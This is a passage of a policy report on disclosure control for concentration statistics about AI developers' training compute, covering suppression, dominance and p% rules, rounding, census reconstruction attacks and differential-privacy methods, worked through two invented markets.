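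EU merger control offers some guidance, because the Commission regularly redacts confidential market shares from the decisions it publishes. *Tabel de concordanță* (2016), from Moldova's competition authority, Consiliul Concurenței, reproduces the Commission's guidance on these redactions. Under this guidance, a market share can be a business secret, but aggregate information normally is not. The fact that a share is above or below a certain level, or that a company is larger than its competitors, is also not normally a business secret.

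An outsider can infer from an HHI of 2,750 that the leader has at least 27.5 percent of the market, and the guidance normally allows that kind of disclosure. But a lower and an upper limit can be so close together that they effectively reveal the leader's share. In Market B, the second company learns that the leader has between 69.7 and 70.1 percent.

In a 2008 note included in a collection of EU merger rules (European Commission, 2021), the Commission's competition department considers ranges of ten percentage points suitable for protecting business secrets, except in unusual circumstances. For shares below 10 percent, the ranges are five points wide. US trade rules on the eCFR website, by contrast, generally allow public summaries of confidential data to give a number within 10 percent of the actual figure.

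Neither standard applies to AI developers' filings, but both are useful for comparison. In Market A, the HHI gives the second company a range of 10.5 points, about as wide as the Commission's. Adding CR4 narrows the range to 8.8 points, while adding the company's knowledge of its own rank instead of CR4 narrows it to 5.8. In Market B, the HHI alone gives a range of less than half a point. Statistical offices use the p% and dominance rules to test more formally how closely someone can estimate a respondent's figure.

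The harm also depends on what a rival could do with the number, so a fixed width cannot settle the question. Suppose that each company in Market A has trained only one model, and a rival that wants to match the leader knows only that the leader's model took between 1.6 and 2.1 × 10^26 operations. The rival would need a budget about a third higher at the top of that range than at the bottom, but the range is still much better than a public estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three. If each company's figure instead covers several models, it reveals less about how efficiently the company trains any one of them.

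Information can also lose its status as a business secret as it ages. Under the Commission's guidance, five years can be enough, unless the company shows that the information is still essential to its commercial position. Training compute figures may lose their value sooner, since a rival planning its next model has little use for the compute budget of a model the leader has already replaced. A company that objects to a proposed HHI should therefore have to show how closely a rival could estimate its figure, how much closer that is than existing public estimates, and which decision the rival could make better as a result.

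## Suppression, rounding and dominance rules in official statistics

Statistical offices set numerical limits on how closely anyone may estimate one company's data from a published figure. They check each figure against these limits before release. If a figure fails, they either withhold it (called suppression) or publish it in less detail.

The standard checks apply to totals, such as an industry's sales. Statistical offices agree fairly well on these checks, but guides differ on how to check an HHI.

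### Three checks on a total

Suppose *N* companies contribute to a total, *X*. Call the largest contribution *x*₁, the second largest *x*₂, and so on.

The threshold rule sets a minimum number of companies, *T*:

publish only if *N* ≥ *T*

A minimum of three companies keeps one from finding another's exact figure by subtraction. Ritchie calls three the only value with a clear statistical justification, but notes that most organisations now use 5 or 10. The higher minimum leaves a margin for error and makes differencing harder. Some minimums are higher for smaller areas. For data from tax returns, the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), a handbook for researchers, requires at least 3 companies for a national estimate, 10 for a state, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code.

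A statistic covering five AI developers would pass a threshold of 3 or 5 but fail one of 10. The threshold applies to the number of companies, so a total of twelve incidents would fail if they all came from one developer.

The threshold rule ignores size, and a total with a hundred contributors can still consist almost entirely of one company's figure. The dominance rule, also called the (*n*,*k*) rule, limits the share of the largest *n* companies to *k* percent. An office withholds the total if:

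*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X*

With *n* = 1, the dominance rule prevents publication of a total that is nearly the same as the largest company's own figure. With *n* = 2, it also guards against the second-largest company subtracting its own figure from the total to estimate the largest company's. The Census Bureau uses *n* = 2 for data from before 1992.

The p% rule measures more directly how well the second company could estimate the leader. That company can subtract its own figure from the total, which gives *X* − *x*₂. This estimate is too high by the amount that the smaller companies contributed, *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂. An office withholds the total if that error is less than *p* percent of the leader's figure:

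*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

No other company can do better by subtraction alone. If the third company tries, the second company's larger figure remains in its error. If the target is a smaller company, the error is larger in relation to the target. (One sentence in the Census Bureau's handbook states the rule backwards, but its formula is correct.)

With *p* = 15, the total for the invented Market A passes easily. The three smallest companies have 35 percent of the market, well above 6, which is 15 percent of the leader's 40. The second-largest company would estimate the leader's share at 75 percent, far from the true 40. In Market B, the total fails because the three smallest companies have only 8 percent, less than 10.5, which is 15 percent of the leader's 70. The second-largest company would estimate the leader's share at 78 percent, about 11 percent too high.

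With *p* = 10, Market B would pass, by 8 to 7. The owner of the data has to decide how close an estimate is too close, because no formula gives the right value of *p* or *k*.

The Census Bureau uses the p% rule for data from 1992 onwards and keeps its values of *p* and *k* secret. Knowing them would help an intruder. The second company in Market A knows that the other four have 75 percent between them, so the leader has at most 75 percent. If it also knew that the total had passed a 15 percent test, it would know that the three smallest companies had at least 15 percent of the leader's figure, and so that the leader had at most about 65 percent.

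The two dominance tests can give different results because the (*n*,*k*) rule ignores how the largest companies divide their combined share. Suppose the two largest companies in Market B had 46 percent each instead of 70 and 22. Their combined share would still be 92 percent, so a rule with *n* = 2 and *k* = 85 would block the total in both cases. But each would estimate the other's share at 54 percent, which is 17 percent too high, so the p% rule at 15 would allow publication.

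If *p* equals 100 − *k*, the (2,*k*) rule is stricter than the *p*% rule. Ritchie gives an example with 20 contributions, the two largest being £2,301 and £624. The total passes the *p*% rule at *p* = 10 because the other 18 contributions add up to about 13 percent of the largest. It fails the (2,*k*) rule at *k* = 90 because the top two make up just over 90 percent of the total.

#### Are the dominance rules too cautious?

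Ritchie doubts that dominance matters much in practice. The second-largest company may not know that it is second, and it may have little idea how large the others are. In an industry such as British oil, BP and Shell probably know far more about each other than they could learn from a published total.

These are reasonable points for most industries. Ritchie still considers dominance a potential problem when three conditions all hold: outsiders can easily tell which companies are in the sector, each of the two largest is as large as all the smaller ones combined, and those two are easy to identify. Market B meets all three if its companies are well-known AI developers. Market A does not meet the second condition, because its second company has 25 percent and the three smaller ones together have 35.

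### What a withheld total reveals

Dominance rules block publication of a figure when one or two companies account for nearly all of it, so statistics on the most concentrated markets are withheld. Readers can also infer from a withheld figure that one or two companies may dominate that market.

If everyone knows that a market has five companies, a withheld total cannot be the result of a threshold of three. Dominance is the likely reason. Suppose the regulator has also announced that it uses the p% rule at 15. In fractions, a total that fails must satisfy:

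1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂ < 0.15 × *s*₁

The second company is no larger than the first, so 2.15 × *s*₁ must be greater than 1, which means the leader has more than 46.5 percent. The top two together must have more than 85 percent. A reader would learn both facts from a blank space. If the regulator had published the figure in earlier years, the reader would also learn that the market had recently become more concentrated.

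The Census Bureau's *Concentration Ratios* (2006) shows how suppression affected American manufacturing statistics for 2002. The table lists seven industries from that publication, with an HHI for the 50 largest companies in each.

| Industry | Companies | CR4 (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty canning | 115 | 71.0 | 2,799 |
| Tobacco stemming and redrying | 13 | 84.6 | 2,112 |
| Malt | 16 | 91.4 | 2,192 |
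| Breweries | 349 | 90.8 | Withheld |
| Cigarettes | 15 | 95.3 | Withheld |
| Flavoring syrup and concentrate | 144 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Cane sugar refining | 13 | Withheld | Withheld |

The Bureau withheld the HHI for brewing but published it for malt, probably because one or two companies dominated brewing, while the largest malt companies were closer in size. The number of companies does not explain the difference, since brewing had 349 and malt had only 16. Nor does CR4, which was slightly higher for malt. No published HHI for a food, drink or tobacco industry was above 2,800. Market A's HHI of 2,750 is below that level, and Market B's HHI of 5,414 is above it.

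Anyone could still calculate a minimum for the cigarette industry's suppressed Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The four largest companies had 95.3 percent of the industry, and the HHI would be lowest if their shares were equal, so it was at least 2,270.

Withheld figures can also bias research. Rosenbluth's *Measures of Concentration* (1955) left three industries out of a sample drawn from 1935 data because the government had not published their four-company shares. *Still Insignificant* (2025), by the think tank ITIF, found that only 42 of 889 industries had a four-firm concentration ratio (CR4) of at least 80 percent in 2022. Such a count would omit any industry whose ratio the Census Bureau had withheld, even if it was among the most concentrated.

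### Hidden cells that readers can recover

Blanking one figure in a table is often not enough to keep it confidential. The invented table below gives training compute in units of 10^24 operations. One figure fails the p% rule, so the regulator replaces it with "D", following the convention on the Census Bureau's *Disclosure* page.

| | Language models | Image and video models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
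| Region 1 | 310 | 90 | 400 |
| Region 2 | 120 | D | 155 |
| Region 3 | 150 | 45 | 195 |
| **Total** | 580 | 170 | 750 |

A reader can recover the missing figure from its row (155 − 120 = 35) or its column (170 − 90 − 45 = 35).

Hiding the 120 as well would stop readers from calculating the 35 from its row total, but not from its column total. The regulator has to hide at least two figures in every affected row and column. It could, for example, hide the 120, the 150 and the 45 along with the original 35, which makes four of the six regional figures. A reader then knows only that the two hidden figures in the image and video column add up to 80, so the original figure could be anything from 0 to 80.

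The extra gaps are called secondary suppressions, or complementary suppressions in the Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy*. They leave the totals unchanged and make a gap less informative, because a reader cannot tell which of the four figures failed the test. A regulator that publishes a single number about AI developers has no other cells to suppress for this purpose.

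According to *Quantitative Data*, an online guide to output checking, the programs tauArgus and sdcTable can choose the extra cells to suppress across several linked tables. Staff must first enter a description of each table, which is worthwhile for an office that produces the same tables every year.

Concentration ratios can also disclose a company's data, because subtracting a ratio from 100 gives the combined share of the companies left out. In 2002, American sugar manufacturing had 52 companies, and the Census Bureau withheld the share of the largest 50. Publishing it would have revealed the combined share of the last two, and each of them could then have subtracted its own share to find the other's.

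In a market of five companies, this problem rules out every informative concentration ratio. CR3 leaves out two companies and CR4 leaves out one. If a ratio must include at least three companies and leave out at least three, a regulator needs six companies in the market to publish CR3 and seven to publish CR4.

### Rounding and ranges

A statistical office can publish a figure less precisely instead of withholding it. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order from June, calls this coarsening and makes it the preferred method for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Coarsening includes rounding, grouping and the use of ranges. The two agencies may suppress a figure only as a last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usefulness of the product. The order also bans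 adding random noise, which the next section discusses.

The order may not change business statistics much at first. Suppression already protects most economic indicators, and these will not be affected, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). One series that used noise, the Quarterly Financial Report, will go back to suppression.

Coarser rounding protects a company more. The Census Bureau tells researchers in its handbook to round most statistics to four significant digits. That would not protect companies in Market B, whose HHI of 5,414 already has only four digits.

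Coarser rounding gives more protection. If the regulator rounded Market B's index to the nearest 100, the second company's range for the leader's share would widen only slightly, from between 69.7 and 70.1 percent to between 69.2 and 70.3 percent. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 would widen it to between 61.1 and 70.7 percent, close to the ten-point ranges the European Commission uses for business secrets. The published figures would then be 3,000 for Market A and 5,000 for Market B, so readers could still tell that Market B was much more concentrated.

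### Why American ratios start with four companies

The Census Bureau has long calculated concentration ratios from the confidential returns that businesses must file. It publishes the shares held by the largest 4, 8, 20 and 50 companies in each industry. According to its *Economic Census* page, only the manufacturing reports for 2002 also included the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). ITIF found that the 2022 data included the index for only some industries.

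One account of why four became the standard number of companies in a concentration ratio is that the US government could not publish figures on fewer. The best support comes from Nutter's *Industrial Concentration*, an encyclopedia article whose references end in 1966. Nutter explains that official sources in the United States did not reveal data for fewer than four companies at a time, while the minimum in Canada and the United Kingdom was three, so researchers usually worked with ratios for multiples of three or four companies.

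Other evidence fits this account. Rosenbluth reports that researchers used four- and eight-company shares for the United States and three-company shares for Britain. The American series goes from 4 companies to 8, 20 and then 50, so subtracting one ratio from the next always gives the combined share of at least four companies.

But the practice was not uniform. The Federal Trade Commission published the shares of fixed assets held by the largest one, two, three and four companies in each of 26 industries in 1947. Having four companies did not guarantee publication either, since some ratios are missing from the 1935 data.

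Disclosure rules probably explain why the Census ratios started at four companies, but they do not fully explain why the Bureau still uses that number, since the minimum in its handbook for researchers is now three. The Bureau has plausibly kept four so that new ratios can be compared with decades of old ones. This history gives an AI regulator a reason not to assume that CR4 is inherently safe or informative, because the measure suited industries with dozens or hundreds of companies.

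### The Census Bureau's rules for researchers

Approved outside researchers can analyse the Census Bureau's confidential data in secure research centres, but staff check their results before release. The Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) prohibits researchers from revealing even whether a particular company is in the data. It also prohibits output that comes "too close" to revealing a company's value or presence.

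For business data, researchers must show how many companies are behind each result and whether the result passes the relevant dominance test. If the data cover years before and after 1992, they must apply both tests. They must also check any group that a reader could isolate by comparing two results. For instance, a researcher who publishes a list of the top five industries must run the tests on each of the five and on all other industries combined. The Bureau will not approve a figure that it has withheld from its own tables.

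The most important rule for an HHI is that researchers must test the original data, not the statistic calculated from it. To publish a measure of productivity, for example, they have to test the sales or employment figures that went into it. The handbook does not mention the HHI by name, but the same approach would require a p% test on the companies' compute before anyone could publish an HHI of compute. With p set at 15 percent, Market A would pass and Market B would fail.

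Even a result that passed would need further review, because the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board must approve output with fewer than 30 companies for each estimate. A single HHI for five companies is one estimate based on five companies.

### Two British guides that disagree about the HHI

Griffiths and colleagues, in their handbook for staff at British research facilities, apply the same rule to the HHI and ordinary concentration ratios, which is that no single company may account for more than a set share of the market, often 40 percent. They do not explain why the limit should be 40 percent. Under that limit, Market B would fail, and Market A, whose leader has exactly 40 percent, would pass only if a share equal to the limit were allowed.

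They illustrate the risk with oil refining, where the top three of 13 companies together have 70 percent, and infer that one company probably dominates. But the three could also have about 23 percent each, so a checker has to look at the individual figures.

If a result fails, Griffiths and colleagues suggest using the wider ratio discussed earlier, adding noise, rounding the result or giving a range. They also suggest ranking industries from most to least competitive without giving the ratios. As a last resort, the researcher can withhold the figures and describe the extent of competition in words. A regulator with only one market cannot rank industries, but it could rank years by stating whether concentration had risen or fallen since the previous one.

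Ritchie's SACRO guide treats a concentration ratio like any other total because it is a simple sum of shares. The guide classifies totals as "unsafe", which means that a checker must apply the threshold and dominance rules. It puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in a separate class, non-linear concentration ratios, which it calls "safe" below a limit such as 0.81.

That limit is the square of 0.9. Once a company has more than 90 percent of a market, the other companies' shares hardly affect the square root of the HHI. Below that level, Ritchie relies mainly on the fact that different sets of shares can produce the same index.

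The guide's evidence casts some doubt on the limit. In one example, the shares are 81, 12 and 7 percent. The HHI is 0.68, well below the largest share of 0.81, but its square root overstates that share by only about 1 percent. In an appendix, Ritchie acknowledges not having found a simple dominance rule for the HHI. The appendix proposes that automatic checks compare the square root of the index with the largest share and reject the result if the difference is below a threshold chosen by the data owner.

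Market B passes the guide's first check but would fail the second if the data owner required a gap of at least 10 percent between the square root of its HHI and the leader's true share. The square root is 0.736, only 5 percent above the true share of 0.70.

The table compares these rules, using a p% value of 15 and a minimum gap of 10 percent.

| Check | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| At least three companies in the total | Pass | Pass |
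| p% rule on the total | Pass | Fail |
| Largest company no more than 40 percent (Griffiths and colleagues) | Just passes | Fail |
| HHI below 0.81 (Ritchie) | Pass | Pass |
| Square root of HHI not close to largest share (Ritchie's appendix) | Pass | Fail |
| CR3 or CR4 with at least three companies left out | Fail | Fail |

The disagreement could have practical effects. *Quantitative Data* reports that all British social science facilities plan to adopt the SACRO software, which implements the guide's classes. Checkers can override its recommendations, so a checker who knows the industry could still block the release of an HHI like Market B's. The designers had in mind researchers with data on many companies or people, so the checker's judgement matters more when the data cover five competitors.

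None of these checks tests what the second company can learn from the HHI, but the reasoning behind the p% rule can. The rule compares the leader's true figure with the highest value that the second company cannot rule out. If the second company knows only the total, that value is 75 percent of Market A, which is 88 percent too high. If it also knows the exact HHI, the value is 42.0 percent, which is only 5 percent too high. Market A therefore passes at 15 percent if the regulator publishes only the total, but fails if it adds the exact HHI.

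That test may be stricter than necessary, because it considers only overestimates. The second company in Market A also cannot rule out that the leader's share is as low as 31.5 percent, which is 21 percent below the actual share. A regulator could reasonably decide that this leaves enough uncertainty. It could not reasonably decide that for Market B, where the lowest and highest possible values are both within half a percent of the leader's actual share.

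## Added noise and synthetic data, from the census to company data

A statistical office can change a figure slightly at random before publishing it, instead of withholding or rounding it. Readers still learn roughly what the figure is, but subtraction no longer gives them an exact answer. Most of the theory comes from population censuses, where each respondent is one among millions.

### Census records and the older protections

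Census microdata are the individual records behind the published tables. Each row describes one person, with columns such as age, sex, race and place of residence. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Census Bureau protected the 2010 records by swapping some households with others elsewhere, so an unusual household might appear in the wrong place. The Bureau considered microdata riskier than tables at the time, so it released only a 10 percent sample of the records, cut off extreme values, altered some ages and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

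The tables got no further protection. They gave counts for single census blocks, some with only one resident, on the assumption that combining people into totals hides individuals' information.

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this assumption can fail. Suppose each of *n* people has a secret yes or no, and an office publishes the number of yeses in many overlapping groups, each with a small error. If the errors are well below √*n*, an attacker with enough of these counts can work out almost everyone's answer. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, so errors of five or ten would not protect them. An office therefore has to publish fewer statistics or accept larger errors. The second company in the invented Market A carried out the same kind of attack on a small scale when it combined CR3, CR4 and the HHI to recover every share.

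### Rebuilding the 2010 records

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census. To test how much they revealed, Abowd and colleagues took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and tried to rebuild each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. This is sometimes trivial. For example, three tables together show that the only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the researchers used software that searches for a set of records consistent with every table.

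In 70 percent of occupied blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables when ages were grouped. An attacker can confirm this without seeing any confidential data. Nationwide, 91.9 percent of the rebuilt records matched an original record when ages were grouped, and 46.6 percent matched on exact age.

Because the rebuilt records had no names, the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to commercial files that listed people's names and addresses. This put a name to 166 million records, and for 68 million of them the race and ethnicity were also correct. When the researchers used data from the census itself, the best an attacker could have, correct matches rose to 208.5 million, or 78 percent of those attempted.

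#### The critics and the replies

Critics mostly accept that outsiders can rebuild the census records. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, argue that this takes only simple arithmetic for over 90 percent of the population, so the Bureau must have known in 2010 that it was possible. They dispute that the rebuilt records identify anyone. If a block has ten white, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24, an attacker can assign their names to the ten records in any order and still get every woman's race right. By their count, only 17.4 percent of people were the only person of their sex and age group in their block, so most matches between names and records were random.

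The reconstruction attack is also weak on exact ages. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) found 308,880 ways to assign exact ages to 13 men in one Wyoming tract. Among ten reconstructions, any two gave the same identity to only 16 percent of the records on average.

Guessing can also do almost as well as the attack. With the best attacker data, assuming that everyone belongs to their block's largest racial and ethnic group was right 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for the reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that such guesses are an ordinary use of census data, not an attack.

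Abowd and colleagues concede that the national totals are hard to interpret. They rely instead on about 3.4 million people who are unique in their block by sex and age group, do not belong to its largest racial and ethnic group, and live where only one set of records fits the tables. When the attack found a match, it gave the person's race and ethnicity correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 4 percent for guessing the block's largest group.

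That answers the objection about random matches for only about 1 percent of the population. It shows that people could be exposed, but *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

For companies, the 1 percent matter most. A dominant AI developer is always unusual, and it has no similar neighbours to hide among.

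### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one respondent's data can affect what an office publishes. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one respondent's data. A random publication method *M* satisfies the definition with privacy parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

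A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with one value as with another. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.72. If an intruder thinks two values are equally likely before publication, a result at ε = 1 can raise the intruder's confidence in one of them to at most 73 percent.

Differential privacy limits only how much a person's own answers add to what others can learn about her. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 percent of people are white. Anyone can still guess from that figure that a particular resident is white, but they could make the same guess if she had not answered the census.

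The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The office first works out the statistic's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that changing one respondent's data could move it. It then adds a random number *z* from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

density of *z* = (1/2*b*) × e^(−|*z*|/*b*), with *b* = Δ/ε

Changing one respondent's data moves the true statistic by at most Δ, so the probability density of any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*), which is e^ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × *b*.

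Changing one person's record changes the count of women in a district by at most 1. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the published count is within 3 of the true count 95 percent of the time. An error of 3 is trivial for a district with 50,000 women but large for a block with four.

Each additional statistic weakens the protection. If an office publishes two results from the same data, each at ε = 1, their combined limit is ε = 2. An office therefore sets a total ε, called the privacy budget, and divides it among its tables.

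### The 2020 Census

The Census Bureau used a variant of this method for the 2020 census. It added noise to counts at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* notes that the noise is the same size for all counts within a level, so it distorts small counts more in relative terms. The Bureau then adjusted the results to remove impossible values such as negative counts.

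State populations remained exact, but the populations of counties, tracts, block groups and blocks did not. The 2010 Census had kept even block populations exact. Muralidhar and Ruggles add that the Bureau advised against using results for individual blocks.

Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. The table gives the share of rebuilt records that matched an original on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. A lower share means better privacy, but also less accurate detail.

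| Residents in block | 2010 method (%) | 2020 method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74.0 | 8.0 |
| 10–49 | 93.0 | 18.2 |
| 100–249 | 92.2 | 38.5 |
| 1,000 or more | 91.7 | 76.0 |
| All blocks | 91.9 | 36.6 |

For the most exposed group, the attack's accuracy fell from 95 percent to about 22 percent, close to what guessing in proportion to the block's racial and ethnic mix would achieve. Swapping half of all households would still have left accuracy at 76 percent or more.

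#### The dispute over accuracy and privacy

In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, Ruggles (2024) calls the added error unnecessary and suggests that the new method may protect people less well than the old one. Muralidhar and Ruggles list some absurd results, such as blocks with children but no adults and blocks with households but no people.

They also criticise the privacy parameter. The Bureau began with ε = 4.2 and raised it in steps to 39.91 after users complained about the accuracy of the test data. At that level, the formula allows a result to be about 2 × 10^17 times as likely with one person's answers as with another's, which is no practical limit. The Bureau's defenders can answer that ε is an upper limit on the privacy loss from all the person tables combined, and that the simulated attack failed. The failure is good evidence about one kind of attack, but it does not provide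 the mathematical guarantee that made differential privacy attractive.

The National Academies advise the US government on science. Their report *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) treats confidentiality as an important objective that should not override the public's need for useful data.

The US government has since abandoned the method. According to the Census Bureau, the June 2026 order that made coarsening the preferred method also rules out record swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau plans to publish a test product for the 2030 Census in mid-2027. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, predicts that the change will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both in *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a statement co-signed by other computer scientists.

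The Department of Commerce order covers only the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so Cal OES and the AI Office could still add noise to the statistics they publish.

### The HHI of five companies

Suppose a regulator wants to publish the HHI of five companies' compute under differential privacy, on the scale from 0 to 1. If the companies are equal, the index is 0.2. If one company's value then becomes enormous, the index approaches 1. Replacing one value can therefore move it by up to 0.8. At ε = 1, *b* is 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of:

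√2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.13

The noise is typically larger than the whole scale. In Market A, whose true HHI is 0.275, the published value would fall outside the possible range of 0.2 to 1 about two times in three. If the regulator published a value for each of the invented markets, Market A would appear more concentrated than Market B 42 percent of the time.

Cutting the standard deviation to 0.05 would make the figure useful, but would require ε = 22.6. A result could then be almost 7 billion times as likely with one value as with another.

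A better mechanism cannot solve this. Suppose the leader in Market A alone increases its compute, from 40 units to 153. The HHI rises from 2,750 to 5,413, almost exactly Market B's level. Because only one company's data have changed, differential privacy at ε = 1 requires the two situations to produce similar results. If both were equally likely beforehand, a reader could identify the true one at most 73 percent of the time, whatever method the regulator used.

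Having more companies does not solve the problem either. With *n* companies, the sensitivity of the HHI is 1 − 1/*n*, because any one of them could in theory grow to hold almost the whole market. A count of people avoids this problem because each person adds at most one to the total.

The guarantee works for a census because the useful patterns remain when any one person's record changes. In Market B, the leader's squared share makes up 91 percent of the concentration index, so a figure that hardly depends on the leader, as the guarantee requires, cannot show how concentrated the market is.

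### Multiplicative noise

Company data are hard to protect this way even when there are thousands of companies. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, explain that methods designed for data about people perform poorly because business data are highly skewed and extreme values often account for much of a statistic. Several methods therefore give companies a weaker guarantee than full differential privacy.

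The oldest of these methods multiplies each value by a random factor. Timothy Evans, Laura Zayatz and John Slanta described it in a 1998 article on data about establishments, which are single business locations such as a shop or factory. The factor might be near 0.9 or 1.1 but is never very close to 1, so every value changes noticeably. The values for all of a company's establishments change in the same direction, so the changes do not cancel out within the company.

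The Census Bureau used such factors from 2007 in County Business Patterns, its yearly figures on establishments, employment and payroll. According to the Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology*, each published figure had a flag showing whether noise had changed it by less than 2 percent, by 2 to 5 percent, or by 5 percent or more. From 2017 the Bureau also required at least three establishments behind each figure. EIG's *A new threat to economic data* points out that the 2026 order also ends this use of noise.

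The errors largely cancel out when a total covers many similar establishments. With factors of 0.9 or 1.1, a total of 100 equal values is typically off by 1 percent. In general:

typical error of the total = 10 percent × √HHI

This gives 5.2 percent for Market A and 7.4 percent for Market B. A regulator must be careful about publishing the expected error next to a noisy total, because anyone who knew the size of the factors could calculate the HHI from that error.

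#### A worked case

Suppose the regulator draws the factors below and calculates the HHI from the changed values.

| Company | Factor | Market A: true | Market A: noisy | Market B: true | Market B: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.1 | 40 | 44.0 | 70 | 77.0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 25 | 22.5 | 22 | 19.8 |
| Third | 1.1 | 20 | 22.0 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Fifth | 1.1 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
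| **Total** | | 100 | 103.0 | 100 | 105.2 |
| **HHI** | | 2,750 | 2,863 | 5,414 | 5,743 |

The published index is 4 percent too high for Market A and 6 percent too high for Market B. Over all possible draws, it would range from 2,583 to 2,986 in Market A and from 4,981 to 5,867 in Market B. The ranges don't overlap, so readers could always tell the two markets apart. The typical error is about 110 points in Market A and 270 in Market B.

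To test the protection, suppose the second company knows its own true share and the size of the factors, but not whether each value was raised or lowered. It has to consider every combination of factors that could have produced the published index.

| Market | Leader's true share (%) | Second company's range with exact HHI (%) | Second company's range with noisy HHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 31.5–42.0 | 31.4–47.5 |
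| B | 70 | 69.7–70.1 | 68.8–75.3 |

In Market A, the upper limit is now 19 percent above the leader's true share, so the figure would pass a test modelled on the p% rule with *p* = 15, which the exact HHI failed. In Market B, the upper limit is less than 8 percent above the leader's true share, so the figure still fails.

Protection also depends on the random draw. If the leader's value in Market A went down and all the others went up, the regulator would publish 2,583. The second company could then conclude that the leader had at most 42.8 percent, which is only 7 percent above the true figure. The regulator can check for this before publication, but it cannot simply redraw until the result looks safe, because a rival that knew about the practice could rule out the rejected draws.

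The regulator also has to keep each company's factor the same from year to year. If it drew new factors each year, a rival could average several years' figures and remove much of the noise.

### Protecting a company's size within a factor

Samuel Haney and colleagues (2017) kept the mathematical guarantee but narrowed what it covers. They worked with Census Bureau data on employers and their workers. Because outsiders often know roughly how large an establishment is, their definition protects only its exact size, within a chosen factor. With a factor of 1.1, the results must look similar whether an establishment has 1,000 workers or 1,100, but they can look very different if it has 10,000.

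The paper found that at ε = 1 or more, its new methods added about as much error as the Bureau's existing protections, and sometimes less. The new methods were less accurate for some of the more complex statistics.

The same idea makes noise practical for the HHI. If a company with share *s*, written as a fraction, grows by a small proportion *t*, the index changes by about:

2*s*(*s* − HHI) × *t*

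With five companies, one company's growth moves the index most when that company has about 71 percent of the total and the other four have equal shares. Growth of 10 percent can then move the index by 0.025, compared with the change of 0.8 that ordinary differential privacy must allow for. At ε = 1, Laplace noise scaled to 0.025 has a standard deviation of 0.035, or about 350 points on the 10,000-point scale.

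An index with that error would place Market A below Market B more than 9,999 times in 10,000. If the published value for Market B equaled the true one, the second company could infer with 95 percent confidence that the leader's share was between about 63 and 75 percent. That range is slightly wider than the ten points the European Commission's competition department normally considers enough to protect a business secret.

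The regulator gives up protection against larger differences. A result could be up to about 1,400 times as likely if the leader had 40 units of compute as if it had 80. That may be acceptable, since public estimates already show the rough sizes of the largest developers. Repeated publication is a greater concern because after four yearly figures from similar data, each at ε = 1, the combined limit is ε = 4 and their average has half as much noise as a single figure.

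### Per-record differential privacy

Another approach gives each company its own privacy parameter, usually with weaker protection for larger companies. Jeremy Seeman and colleagues introduced it in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023). In its simplest form, a function ε(*r*) replaces the constant ε in the definition, where *r* is the record that changes. The office publishes this function, so a company can see how much protection a business of its size gets.

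Suppose a regulator adds Laplace noise with *b* = 100 to the sum of squared shares, and everyone knows the total compute. The typical error is about 140 points, which is very good. A company's privacy parameter is then its squared share divided by 100:

| Company | Market A: ε | Market B: ε |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 16 | 49 |
| Smallest | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The smallest companies get strong protection and the largest get practically none. This tradeoff is sensible in a table where a few large employers are already well known and thousands of small ones are not, but in a market of five AI developers, the leader's figure needs the most protection.

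Later work is meant to protect the largest records better. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) lets the privacy parameter grow much more slowly with a company's influence, in some versions only logarithmically. Its tests included 323,402 simulated establishment records in 1,095 combinations of county and industry. A dataset of only five records would have far fewer small values to average out the extra noise.

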